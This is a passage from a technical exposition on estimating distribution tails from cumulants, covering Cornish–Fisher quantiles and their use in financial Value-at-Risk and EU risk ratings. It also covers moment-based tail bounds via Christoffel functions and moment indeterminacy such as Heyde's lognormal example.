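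Even when all the cumulants of X are finite, one large term can dominate the tail of the sum. If the tail of X falls like $e^{-x^\alpha}$ with α between 0 and 1, the exponent for one large term equals the normal exponent when $(z\sqrt n)^\alpha=z^2/2$. The crossover is therefore at a multiple of $n^{\alpha/(2(2-\alpha))}$, which is $n^{1/6}$ for α = 1/2. Döring and colleagues point out that the range in the method of cumulants grows at the same rate, so a better proof could improve its constants but not its power of n.

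The simple formula for one large term may not be accurate just beyond the crossover. *Singularity analysis for heavy-tailed random variables* (2015) studies integer-valued variables with tails like $e^{-(\log x)^\beta}$, where β > 2. One large term starts to dominate at around $(\log n)^{\beta/2}$ standard deviations, but the formula becomes accurate only well beyond $(\log n)^{\beta-1}$. In between, ordinary fluctuations in the other terms change how large the big term has to be, by enough to affect its probability.

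## Cornish–Fisher quantiles and their record in financial risk

The methods so far start from a threshold and estimate the probability of exceeding it. A bank that must hold reserves for all but the worst 1% of days instead knows the probability and needs the threshold, which is called the *Value-at-Risk* (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR of €10 million means the bank expects to lose more than €10 million on one day in a hundred. The Cornish–Fisher formula, which E. A. Cornish and R. A. Fisher published in the 1930s, estimates such thresholds from the first few cumulants.

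### Inverting the Edgeworth expansion

Let p be the given probability and z the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, so Q(z) = p. We want the corresponding point y for the standardised variable Z, so that P(Z > y) = p. Write y = z + a + b, where a shrinks like 1/√n and b like 1/n, and put this into the Edgeworth tail formula with two corrections. Expanding around z gives

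$$Q(y)\approx Q(z)-(a+b)\varphi(z)+\tfrac12a^2z\,\varphi(z),\qquad He_2(y)\varphi(y)\approx\bigl[He_2(z)-a\,He_3(z)\bigr]\varphi(z).$$

The total has to equal Q(z), so the terms of each size must cancel separately. Those of size 1/√n give $a=\lambda_3He_2(z)/6$, and those of size 1/n give

$$b=\frac{\lambda_4}{24}He_3(z)+\frac{\lambda_3^2}{72}\bigl[z\,He_2(z)^2-2He_2(z)He_3(z)+He_5(z)\bigr].$$

The fifth powers of z in the square bracket cancel, which leaves $-4z^3+10z$. The result is the four-cumulant Cornish–Fisher formula:

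$$y=z+\frac{\lambda_3}{6}(z^2-1)+\frac{\lambda_4}{24}(z^3-3z)-\frac{\lambda_3^2}{36}(2z^3-5z).$$

Multiplying y by the standard deviation and adding the mean converts it to the original units.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Cornish-Fisher expansion*, the error is of the order of the first omitted term, which here is $n^{-3/2}$. As with Edgeworth, this holds for a fixed z as n grows. *Non-asymptotic results for Cornish-Fisher expansions* (2016) derives computable error bounds for finite n, provided that such a bound is already known for the Edgeworth expansion.

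### The ten-exponential example

For p = 10⁻³, z is 3.090. The skewness term adds 0.901, the kurtosis term adds 0.506 and the squared-skewness term subtracts 0.484, so y is 4.013. The estimated threshold for S is 10 + 4.013√10 = 22.69, and the true one is 22.66.

| Probability | Exact threshold | Normal | Cornish–Fisher | True probability of exceeding the Cornish–Fisher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
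| 10⁻² | 18.78 | 17.36 | 18.79 | 9.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻³ | 22.66 | 19.77 | 22.69 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 32.71 | 25.03 | 32.88 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 41.74 | 28.97 | 42.15 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At 32.88 the Edgeworth formula, from which this one comes, gives a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 5,000 times too low.

The formula also works in the other direction. Given a threshold, one can solve the cubic equation for z and take Q(z) as the probability. For S, this is the most accurate of the four-cumulant methods at 30 and 40:

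| Threshold | Exact probability | Edgeworth | Truncated saddlepoint | Cornish–Fisher, solved for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.995 × 10⁻³ | 5.53 × 10⁻³ | 4.74 × 10⁻³ | 5.05 × 10⁻³ |
| 30 | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.75 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.14 × 10⁻⁹ |

### Why it works for S but not for every distribution

One general reason is that Cornish–Fisher puts the correction inside the normal tail function, whereas Edgeworth multiplies the normal density by it. For S at 40, this moves the threshold from 9.49 standard deviations to 5.73, close to the 5.68 that the Lugannani–Rice formula uses. The estimate therefore contains a factor of $e^{-16.4}$, compared with $e^{-45}$ for Edgeworth.

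The other part is specific to S. If a tail falls roughly like $e^{-x}$, the threshold grows like z²/2, and the skewness term in the formula is also quadratic in z. The cubic terms would eventually break this agreement, but their combined coefficient, $\lambda_4/24-\lambda_3^2/18$, is only 0.003 for S. The coefficient is zero when the ratio of excess kurtosis to squared skewness is 4/3, which is close to the ratio of 3/2 for sums of exponentials.

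The cubic terms generally dominate far into the tail. Jaschke (2001), in *The Cornish-Fisher-Expansion in the Context of Delta-Gamma-Normal Approximations*, shows that if y grows like $cz^d$, the density falls roughly like $e^{-(y/c)^{2/d}/2}$. With four cumulants d is usually 3, so the formula produces a tail that is heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law, whatever the true tail is.

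The Cornish–Fisher formula puts the threshold too high for the mean of five variables distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, which is a bounded variable. The mean exceeds 0.9 with probability 8.1 × 10⁻⁶, but the formula gives 0.94 for that probability. The true probability of exceeding 0.94 is about 12 times lower. The error in the threshold is larger for the sum of 1,000 Student's t variables from the previous section. That sum exceeds 10 standard deviations with probability 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the formula gives a threshold of 6.1 standard deviations for the same probability, because an excess kurtosis of 0.006 hardly changes the normal value.

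### When a rarer event gets a lower threshold

A rarer event must have a higher threshold, so y has to increase with z. Its derivative is a quadratic in z,

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_4}{8}-\frac{\lambda_3^2}{6}\right)z^2+\frac{\lambda_3}{3}z+\left(1-\frac{\lambda_4}{8}+\frac{5\lambda_3^2}{36}\right),$$

which is never negative if both brackets are nonnegative and

$$\frac{\lambda_3^2}{9}\le4\left(\frac{\lambda_4}{8}-\frac{\lambda_3^2}{6}\right)\left(1-\frac{\lambda_4}{8}+\frac{5\lambda_3^2}{36}\right).$$

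For the Cornish–Fisher quantile to increase with the probability level, the excess kurtosis has to lie between 0 and 8 when the skewness is zero, and between 1.57 and 8.88 when the skewness is 1. No excess kurtosis meets this condition if the skewness exceeds $6(\sqrt2-1)\approx2.49$ in size. The region of allowed values is much larger than the Gram–Charlier oval, where the skewness can't exceed 1.049.

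S has an excess kurtosis of 0.6, slightly below the minimum of 0.624 that its skewness requires. This affects only the lower tail, at probabilities below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In worse cases, the Cornish–Fisher threshold falls as the event gets rarer, when it should rise. A distribution can have a skewness of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 0, but for these values the formula puts the threshold at 3.52 standard deviations for a one-in-10,000 event, 3.05 for one in a million and 0.67 for one in a billion.

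If the excess kurtosis is too large instead, y decreases near the centre of the distribution. Portfolio Optimizer's *Corrected Cornish-Fisher Expansion* shows this for the daily returns from 1993 to 2023 of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The estimated quantiles between 20% and 40% were positive and those between 60% and 80% were negative. A user who computes only the 99% VaR would not notice, because y still increases in the tails.

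Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Rearranging Edgeworth-Cornish-Fisher Expansions*, propose a simple repair, which is to compute the thresholds for a fine grid of probabilities and sort them. They prove that sorting never increases the average error over the grid and usually reduces it if the original curve decreases anywhere.

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested sorting on means of very skewed gamma variables. With four variables, it cut the average error from 0.24 to 0.09 standard deviations and the largest error from 1.53 to 0.49. With 32, it left both errors unchanged to two decimals. But the guarantee is for the whole curve, and they note that the estimate at a particular threshold can get worse. Sorting only rearranges values the formula has already produced, so it adds no information about the tail.

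### The parameters are not the skewness and kurtosis

Didier Maillard's *A User's Guide to the Cornish Fisher Expansion* warns against using the formula outside the region where it increases. It also warns against assuming that the distribution it describes has the skewness and kurtosis entered into the formula.

That distribution is the one y has when z is standard normal. For zero skewness, $y=z+\lambda_4He_3(z)/24$, and the orthogonality of Hermite polynomials gives a variance of $1+\lambda_4^2/96$. The fourth moment then gives the actual excess kurtosis, which is 1.4 for an input of $\lambda_4=1$, 13.6 for $\lambda_4=4$, and 27.7 for $\lambda_4=6$. In the last case, the variance is also 37.5% too large. For S the discrepancy is tiny, with a skewness of 0.638 instead of 0.632.

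The remedy is to treat λ3 and λ4 in the formula as adjustable numbers, solve for the values that produce the desired skewness and kurtosis, and rescale to unit variance. A Student's t variable with 5 degrees of freedom, a common rough model for daily returns, has an excess kurtosis of 6. The adjusted parameter is about 2.5. This table shows how often the variable really exceeds each estimated threshold:

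| Intended probability | Normal | Cornish–Fisher | Cornish–Fisher, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| 0.1% | 0.52% | 0.007% | 0.063% |

The plain formula is less accurate than the normal approximation at all three levels, while the adjusted formula is more accurate at the last two. The plain formula's thresholds are too high here, so they overstate the risk. But the true tail follows a power law, so further out the true threshold eventually exceeds the one given by any formula of this kind. At a probability of one in a million, the true threshold is 19.2 standard deviations, and the adjusted formula gives 14.1.

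### Portfolios of options

The formula came into wide use in the 1990s. In 1995 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, proposed letting banks estimate their market risk with their own models, and national laws followed around 1998. Jaschke describes the model that became standard for quick calculations:

$$V=\theta+\Delta^\top X+\tfrac12X^\top\Gamma X.$$

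In this model, called *delta-gamma*, V is the change in the portfolio's value and X is a jointly normal vector of changes in share prices, interest rates and so on. Δ contains the portfolio's sensitivity to each of them. Γ describes how those sensitivities change, which matters for options.

V isn't normal, because it contains squares of normal variables, but its cumulants have a closed form. If Σ is the covariance matrix of X, then for r ≥ 2

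$$\kappa_r=\tfrac12(r-1)!\,\operatorname{tr}\bigl((\Gamma\Sigma)^r\bigr)+\tfrac12r!\,\Delta^\top\Sigma(\Gamma\Sigma)^{r-2}\Delta,$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. So a bank can get four cumulants from a few matrix multiplications and put them into the Cornish–Fisher formula, without simulating anything.

The result's accuracy depends on how much a single risk dominates. Suppose V depends only on the square of one normal variable Y, and V is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If the portfolio loses money when Y moves far in either direction, the true 99% VaR is 3.98 standard deviations. The normal approximation gives 2.33 and the four-cumulant formula gives 4.20. For the opposite portfolio, which gains when Y moves far and loses a little when it doesn't, the true VaR is 0.71 and the formula gives 0.04.

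Real portfolios can be much easier for the Cornish–Fisher formula. Jaschke tested it on two portfolios from Bankgesellschaft Berlin, each on two dates, using a model with 928 risk factors. The skewness was at most 0.093 and the excess kurtosis at most 0.012. The formula's 99% VaR differed from an accurate numerical inversion by about two millionths of a standard deviation. This test measured only the formula's numerical error and didn't compare its VaR with the bank's actual losses. The normal approximation would also have done well on distributions so close to normal.

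The earlier comparisons that Jaschke summarises had mixed results. Pichler and Selitsch tested five methods in 1999 and recommended Cornish–Fisher with six cumulants. In the same year, Mina and Ulmer found that the formula was extremely fast but gave unacceptable results for one of four sample portfolios.

Jaschke argues that other errors usually matter more. Estimating Σ from 250 trading days gives an error of about 0.1 standard deviations in the 99% VaR even in the best case, and the quadratic model itself can fail badly. For example, if a portfolio has sold options that lose it a fixed sum with a probability just above 1%, its 99% VaR can approach $\sqrt{99}=9.95$ standard deviations. Even with the exact cumulants, the Cornish–Fisher formula gives −4.7, which is a gain.

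### The EU's risk classes

When the formula uses skewness and kurtosis estimated from past returns, practitioners call the result *modified VaR*. European law requires sellers of packaged investment products, such as funds and insurance policies with an investment component, to give retail customers a short document that includes a risk rating. Annex II of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/653* (2017) includes a version of modified VaR in its rules for calculating that rating.

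For products whose value follows the underlying prices directly or by a constant multiple, and which have enough price history, the rule uses the 97.5% VaR over the recommended holding period:

$$\text{VaR}=\sigma\sqrt N\left(-1.96+\frac{0.474\,\lambda_3}{\sqrt N}-\frac{0.0687\,\lambda_4}{N}+\frac{0.146\,\lambda_3^2}{N}\right)-\frac{\sigma^2N}{2}.$$

This is the Cornish–Fisher formula at z = −1.96. The volatility σ, skewness λ3 and excess kurtosis λ4 are those of logarithmic returns over a single period, usually a day, and are calculated from the past five years of prices. N is the number of periods in the holding period. The formula divides λ3 by √N and λ4 by N, as for a sum of N independent terms, so it treats returns in different periods as independent.

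A second formula converts the VaR into the yearly volatility at which a normal distribution would have the same VaR. That volatility determines a market-risk class from 1 (below 0.5%) to 7 (above 80%).

The corrections hardly matter over long holding periods. For example, a fund with a daily volatility of 1%, a skewness of −0.5 and an excess kurtosis of 10 has returns that are far from normal. Over a five-year holding period of 1,250 trading days, its equivalent volatility is 15.86% with the corrections and 15.82% without them. Both figures fall in class 4, which covers 12% to 20%.

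The regulation is still in force, and its current consolidated version dates from January 2023. The formula was in the European Commission's July 2022 text and is probably still in the current version, because *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2268* (2021), which amended the rules, deals with performance scenarios, costs and past performance, judging by its title. The United Kingdom has revoked its copy of the regulation.

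On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted to change the parent law. The Parliament's research service, EPRS, reports in *Plenary round-up* (2026) that the agreed text makes information on risks, returns and costs more visible. In its press release *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), Renew Europe, the group whose member led the negotiations, describes a new "Product at a glance" section. The vote did not amend the Commission's separate regulation, which contains the formula.

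### What a backtest can show

The usual check on a VaR model is a *backtest*, which counts violations, the days when the loss exceeded the VaR. A correct 99% VaR should have violations on 1% of days.

One year of daily data is weak evidence of whether a VaR model is accurate. In 250 days, a correct 99% VaR has 2.5 violations on average, and five or more with probability 11%. If losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, there is still a 44% chance of four or fewer violations. Backtesting a one-in-a-million threshold would take millions of days of data, and cumulants were supposed to avoid the need for such large samples.

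A model can also have the right number of violations overall but understate the risk in turbulent periods. Suppose that returns are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in calm periods and 1.32 in turbulent ones, and that each kind of period makes up half of the time. The overall variance is 1 and the excess kurtosis is 1.69. Losses exceed the Cornish–Fisher 99% VaR of 2.72 on 0.99% of all days, very close to the 1% target, while they exceed the normal VaR on 2.0%. But practically all of the Cornish–Fisher violations happen in turbulent periods, where the rate is 2%, so the bank is underprotected when it needs the reserves. No fixed set of cumulants can solve this problem, but models that update the volatility every day, such as the GARCH family, address it.

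Aboura and Maillard (2016) tested the formula against option prices, using its distribution to value S&P 500 options in October 2008, during the financial crisis, and in calm May 2015. They report that it could price options fairly in the crisis while staying in the region where the formula increases. This supports the formula as a flexible description of returns, but option prices reflect what traders will pay for protection as well as how often losses occur.

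### The sampling error of estimated cumulants

Delta-gamma cumulants are computed from a model, but modified VaR uses cumulants estimated from past returns, and these estimates become less reliable as the order increases. For $n$ independent normal observations, the standard error of the $r$-th standardised cumulant is about $\sqrt{r!/n}$. With 1,250 days of returns, the standard error is 0.07 for the skewness, 0.14 for the excess kurtosis, 0.76 for the sixth cumulant and 5.7 for the eighth.

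Heavy tails make this much worse, because the fourth powers of the largest few returns dominate the estimate. Suppose a loss of 10 standard deviations replaces one of 1,250 returns that look normal. The fourth power of that loss is 10,000, so it adds 8 to the average fourth power, which was 3. The estimated skewness goes from 0 to −0.7 and the excess kurtosis from 0 to 6.4. The Cornish–Fisher 99% VaR rises from 2.33 to 4.32, even though the 99th percentile of the losses hardly moves. The estimate stays high until that day drops out of the five-year window, then falls back at once.

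The usual standard error for a kurtosis estimate may not exist, because the variance of an average of fourth powers depends on the eighth moment, which is infinite for a Student's t variable with 5 degrees of freedom. That variable's kurtosis is finite, so the estimate converges, but its typical error shrinks only like $n^{-1/5}$. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data, so someone with five years of daily returns would need 160 years of them.

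## How much the moments of a distribution say about its tail

The methods so far get a single estimate from a few cumulants by assuming something about the rest, for example that they are zero. Without such an assumption, the tracked cumulants still limit the tail probability to a range. The first 2k cumulants and the first 2k moments determine each other, and P(X ≥ x) has a largest and a smallest possible value among all distributions with those moments.

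According to Bertsimas and Popescu's *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (1999), Pafnuty Chebyshev posed the problem of finding these limits in 1874, and his student Andrei Markov solved it ten years later. The results are now called the Chebyshev–Markov–Stieltjes inequalities.

### The largest possible tail probability

The upper limit comes from a polynomial. Suppose that q has degree at most k, equals 1 at x and keeps rising beyond x. Then q(X)² is at least 1 whenever X ≥ x, and it is never negative, so

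$$P(X\ge x)\le E[q(X)^2].$$

The right side contains no power of X above 2k, so we can compute it from the known moments. The q that minimizes it gives the best bound.

To find that q, we need the *orthonormal* polynomials of X. These are polynomials $p_0,p_1,p_2,\ldots$, one of each degree, for which the average of $p_i(X)p_j(X)$ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. For a standard normal variable they are $He_j/\sqrt{j!}$. Write $q=\sum a_jp_j$, with j running from 0 to k. Then $E[q(X)^2]=\sum a_j^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

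$$1=q(x)^2=\Bigl(\sum a_jp_j(x)\Bigr)^2\le\sum a_j^2\,\sum p_j(x)^2.$$

The smallest possible average is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{j=0}^{k}p_j(x)^2}.$$

The q that achieves it has k roots. If x is greater than the largest root of $p_k$, all k roots of q are below x, so q keeps rising beyond x and the limit is valid.

This limit is the smallest possible, because a distribution with k + 1 *atoms* (single values with positive probability) attains it. Its atoms are x and the k roots of q, and an atom at y has probability $1/\sum p_j(y)^2$. By a classical theorem on numerical integration, this distribution has the required 2k moments. Since q² is 1 at x and 0 at the other atoms, the average of q² equals the probability of the atom at x.

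As a function of x, this quantity is called the *Christoffel function*. *Suboptimality of Gaussian quadrature for Freud and logistic weights* (2026) defines it as the smallest average of q². *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) describes it as the largest atom that a distribution with the given moments can have at x. To compute it without finding the polynomials, let z be the vector $(1,x,\ldots,x^k)$ and M the matrix of moments $E[X^{i+j}]$, for i and j from 0 to k. The Christoffel function is then $1/(z^\top M^{-1}z)$, the form in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021).

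The lower limit at the same x is zero, because we can build the same kind of distribution with its highest atom anywhere between the largest root of $p_k$ and x. Such a distribution puts no probability at or above x.

When x is closer to the centre, below the largest root of $p_k$, the distribution with an atom at x also has atoms above x. The upper limit is then the total probability of the atoms at or above x, and the lower limit is the same total excluding the atom at x. *A differential version of the Chebyshev-Markov-Stieltjes inequalities* (Gilboa and Peled, 2014) reviews the theory for variables on a bounded interval. In that case too, a single distribution attains both limits, so the gap between them is the probability of its atom at x. *One more proof of the Erdős–Turán inequality* (2009) derives both limits from a pair of polynomials, one above the step from 0 to 1 and the other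 below it.

### Matching the moments of a normal distribution

Suppose that the first 2k moments of X equal those of a standard normal variable, and we want the probability that X is at least 6. With four moments, the sum is

$$1+6^2+\frac{35^2}{2}=649.5,$$

so the largest possible probability is 1/649.5, or 1.5 × 10⁻³. The true normal tail probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Moments matched | Largest possible P(X ≥ 6) | Divided by the normal tail probability |
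|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 27 million |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 million |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 140,000 |
| 8 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,000 |
| 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 16 |
| 26 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.4 |

The smallest possible value is zero in every row. With ten moments, for example, the largest root of $p_5$ is 2.86, so a variable can share ten moments with a normal variable and never exceed 3.

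The first row is the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, $1/(1+x^2)$, which is always stronger than the usual version. Bertsimas and Popescu trace it at least to an exercise in a 1937 textbook and find it strange that later textbooks ignored it. They use it to show how much the central limit theorem depends on independence. If the terms of a sum are uncorrelated but not independent, with equal means and variances, the sum can be six standard deviations above its mean with probability 1/37, however many terms there are.

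In the four-moment case, the extremal distribution has three atoms: −1.157 with probability 41.7%, 0.815 with probability 58.1% and 6 with probability 0.154%. Its mean, variance, skewness and excess kurtosis are 0, 1, 0 and 0. The rare atom supplies two thirds of the fourth moment, which is 2 out of a total of 3. That is what limits its size, because an atom at 6 with probability p contributes $1296p$ to the fourth moment and about 60 million times p to the tenth. (Less artificial distributions can also hide a rare mode, as the next section shows.)

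All of these distributions have the cumulants of a normal distribution up to the order that the expansions in the earlier sections use, so every one of those expansions would give the normal tail probability for all of them. That probability is exact for the normal distribution but too low by a factor of 1.6 million for the three-atom distribution.

### The ten-exponential example

The orthonormal polynomials of S are scaled Laguerre polynomials, a family that plays the same role for gamma distributions as the Hermite polynomials do for the normal. The upper limits are:

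| Threshold | Exact probability | Largest possible, four moments | Largest possible, six moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.995 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻² | 2.6 × 10⁻² |
| 30 | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 40 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The lower limits are again all zero. At 20, the four-moment upper limit is slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound of 4.65 × 10⁻², which uses every cumulant. At 40, it is 79,000 times the true probability. Requiring S to be nonnegative doesn't tighten the four-moment limits, because their extremal distributions already have no negative atoms.

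At these three thresholds, all the four-cumulant estimates from the earlier sections lie inside the permitted range, even the Gram–Charlier estimate at 40, which is too low by a factor of 11 billion. The cumulants alone therefore can't show which estimate is best.

Any method that gives a single number must select one of the distributions that the known moments permit. Su and Wang describe how several common methods do this. Maximum-entropy methods use the least structured density with the given moments, which is the exponential of a polynomial, while Padé methods use a discrete distribution on finitely many points. If the known moments are those of a normal distribution, maximum entropy returns the normal distribution, but its estimate at 6 has no better guarantee than the others.

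### Optimisation and several variables

To find the upper limit, we maximise the probability of an event over all distributions with the given moments. Bertsimas and Popescu study this problem through its *dual*, a second optimisation problem that normally has the same answer. In the dual, we look for the polynomial with the smallest average among those that are at least 1 on the event and nonnegative everywhere else. The polynomial q² above solves the dual for the event X ≥ x.

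For one variable, a computer can solve the dual efficiently for any interval, because the dual becomes a semidefinite programme. A polynomial in one variable is nonnegative everywhere exactly when it is a sum of squares, and one can express that condition by requiring a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues.

With several variables, the problem is still tractable if we know only means and covariances, the variables can take any real values, and the event is convex. From third moments on, Bertsimas and Popescu prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for all cases is unlikely. Even checking whether a cubic polynomial in many variables is ever negative on a given set is as hard as the standard logic problem 3SAT. The journal version, Bertsimas and Popescu (2005), applies semidefinite programmes to several variables as well, for events that polynomial inequalities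 describe.

### "But not much else"

If two distributions share their first 2k moments, their probabilities of exceeding x can differ by at most the Christoffel function at x. Lindsay and Basak (2000), in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*, revived this old bound and gave a simple formula for it. They concluded that a finite set of moments constrains the centre of a distribution very little and the tail much more tightly.

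The moments define the centre of the distribution poorly. For a variable that shares 60 moments with a standard normal one, the bound at zero is 0.223. The extremal distribution has an atom of that size at zero, so its probability of a value of zero or less is 0.61, compared with 0.5 for the normal. Portnoy (2014) showed in *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions* that the atoms of such a distribution are at the roots of a Hermite polynomial, here $He_{31}$.

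Portnoy also corrected Lindsay and Basak's implication that some distribution always attains the bound. When the number of matched even moments is odd, no distribution attains it. Distributions can only approach it as their outermost atoms move off to infinity, and the bound is then the same as with one fewer even moment. So matching 62 moments instead of 60 does not reduce the largest possible error at the median.

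The title concerns absolute differences, so it is consistent with the table, where ten moments allow a tail probability at threshold 6 that is 3,100 times the normal distribution's. Ten moments place the tail probability between zero and three millionths. That range is narrow, but the ratio between two numbers in it can be arbitrarily large.

The upper limit also falls too slowly as the threshold x rises. For large x, the highest power in the sum dominates, so with normal moments the limit is close to $k!/x^{2k}$. Doubling the threshold from 6 to 12 divides the ten-moment limit by about 1,400, to 2.2 × 10⁻⁹, but divides the normal tail probability by about 6 × 10²³. With any finite number of moments, the limit decreases only like a power of x, so its ratio to the normal tail probability grows without bound.

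The number of finite moments is an even weaker guide to how fast the density falls. *Moments do not determine tail* (Chao and Liang, 1994) gives an example of a variable with only a few finite moments whose density decreases steadily and, at some points arbitrarily far out, drops below every power of 1/x.

### When every moment is not enough

For some distributions, the range does not shrink to a single value however many moments are known. These distributions are *moment-indeterminate*, which means that at least one other distribution has the same moments of every order.

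The best-known example is the lognormal variable $X=e^Z$, where Z is standard normal. It has density

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{x\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(\log x)^2/2},\qquad x>0,$$

and its moments are $E[X^k]=e^{k^2/2}$. C. C. Heyde showed in 1963 that for any a between −1 and 1 the density

$$f_a(x)=f(x)\,\bigl[1+a\sin(2\pi\log x)\bigr]$$

has the same moments. Lin (2017), in *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem*, gives the short proof. The factor in brackets is never negative, so we only have to check that the sine term adds nothing to any moment. With u = log x, its contribution to the k-th moment is a times

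$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{ku}\sin(2\pi u)\,\varphi(u)\,du
=e^{k^2/2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\sin(2\pi v)\,\varphi(v)\,dv=0.$$

In the first step, substituting u = v + k turns $e^{ku}\varphi(u)$ into $e^{k^2/2}\varphi(v)$ and leaves the sine unchanged, because k is a whole number. The last integral is zero because the sine is odd and φ is even. The case k = 0 shows that the total probability is still 1.

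The tail probabilities do change:

$$P_a(X>x)=Q(\log x)+a\int_{\log x}^{\infty}\sin(2\pi u)\,\varphi(u)\,du.$$

| Threshold | a = −1 | Lognormal (a = 0) | a = 1 | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.435 | 0.500 | 0.565 | 1.3 |
| 22 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 |
| 450 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.9 |

The thresholds 22 and 450 are near peaks in the relative difference. The peaks get higher further out, and the ratio in the last column eventually grows without limit, roughly like $(\log x)^2/10$.

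Discrete distributions can differ much more. Slides by the probabilist Stoyanov include a family of them with the same moments as the lognormal. The simplest member takes the value $e^n$ for every integer n, with probability proportional to $e^{-n^2/2}$. One of these values is $e^6$, about 403.4, and the next is about 1,097. The probability of exceeding 403 is 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ for the discrete variable and 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the lognormal one. The probabilities of exceeding 404 are 9.1 × 10⁻¹² and 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The discrete tail is about six times as large as the lognormal tail at the first threshold and about 1/107 as large at the second, although the two distributions have the same moments and hence the same cumulants.

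### Conditions for uniqueness

Two classical conditions settle most cases. The Swedish mathematician Torsten Carleman proved in 1926 that the moments determine the distribution if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}E[X^{2k}]^{-1/(2k)}=\infty,$$

which holds when the moments don't grow too quickly. For a variable that is never negative, it is enough that the sum of $E[X^k]^{-1/(2k)}$ is infinite. For the lognormal, the terms of the second sum are $e^{-k/4}$, and their total is finite.

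Mark Krein's condition, from 1945, works in the other direction. If X has a positive density f and finite moments, and

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{-\log f(x)}{1+x^2}\,dx<\infty,$$

then X is moment-indeterminate. The integral is finite when the tail falls slowly enough. For positive variables, one integrates over positive x and replaces f(x) by f(x²). The lognormal then has a numerator that grows only like $(\log x)^2$, so the integral is finite.

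Neither condition is necessary. *Non-classical Tauberian and Abelian type criteria for the moment problem* (2018) recounts how Heyde shifted probability to a single point at the origin to produce distributions that fail Carleman's condition but are still determined by their moments. But for densities with sufficiently regular tails, Lin shows that the distribution is moment-indeterminate if and only if the integral in Krein's condition is finite. *New Sufficient Conditions for Moment Determinacy* (2025) adds criteria that depend on the tails and allow any behaviour near zero.

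The moments of even a simple function of a normal variable X can fail to determine its distribution. Berg (1988), in *The Cube of a Normal Distribution is Indeterminate*, proved this for X³ and every higher odd power. Berg also showed that the moments of |X|^α determine its distribution if and only if α is at most 4. So the moments determine the distribution of X⁴ but not that of X³, even though X⁴ has heavier tails.

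The reason is that a variable with two tails needs lighter tails than a positive variable does. If the density falls like $e^{-|x|^\beta}$, apart from constants and powers of x, β has to be at least 1 for a symmetric variable and at least 1/2 for a positive one. The density of X³ has β = 2/3, which is too small for a symmetric variable but would be enough for a positive one such as |X|³. X⁴ is positive and has β = 1/2, exactly at the limit.

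Berg's alternative densities for the cube of a Gaussian variable have the same moments as the original density, but multiply it by an oscillating factor that can range from 0 to 2. Unlike the moments, the characteristic function always determines a distribution. *The Characteristic Function of the Cube of a Gaussian Random Variable* (Boukas, 2025) computes it for this case. According to Lin, the moments determine the distribution of the product of two independent exponential variables, but not of three.

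Either of two common assumptions guarantees uniqueness. The first is that |X| never exceeds some bound B. Then every term of Carleman's sum is at least 1/B, so the sum is infinite. The second is that $E[e^{tX}]$ is finite for all t in some interval around zero, which is also the condition in Cramér's theorem. Then $E[X^{2k}]$ is at most $c^k(2k)!$ for some constant c. Since (2k)! is less than $(2k)^{2k}$, the k-th term of Carleman's sum is at least $1/(2k\sqrt c)$, so the sum is again infinite. S satisfies the second assumption, so its full set of cumulants determines its tail exactly.

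### Why uniqueness gives no rate

Whether moments uniquely determine a distribution depends on the whole infinite sequence, and no finite number of moments is enough to establish it. The first 2k moments of a lognormal distribution also belong to a distribution with k + 1 atoms, which is bounded and therefore determined by its moments. Conversely, a distribution with a small lognormal component can share its first 2k moments with a normal distribution, even though its full sequence of moments does not determine it. Ten moments therefore give the same range of possible tail probabilities whether or not the full sequence determines the true distribution.

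Theorems that do give a rate concern absolute differences. Lin quotes a result of Klebanov and Mkrtchyan from 1980 for two distributions with the same first 2n moments. It bounds the *Lévy distance* between them, which measures how far one must shift the cumulative distribution curve of one, both sideways and vertically, to cover that of the other. If $C_n$ is the sum of the first n terms in Carleman's condition, the distance is at most a constant times

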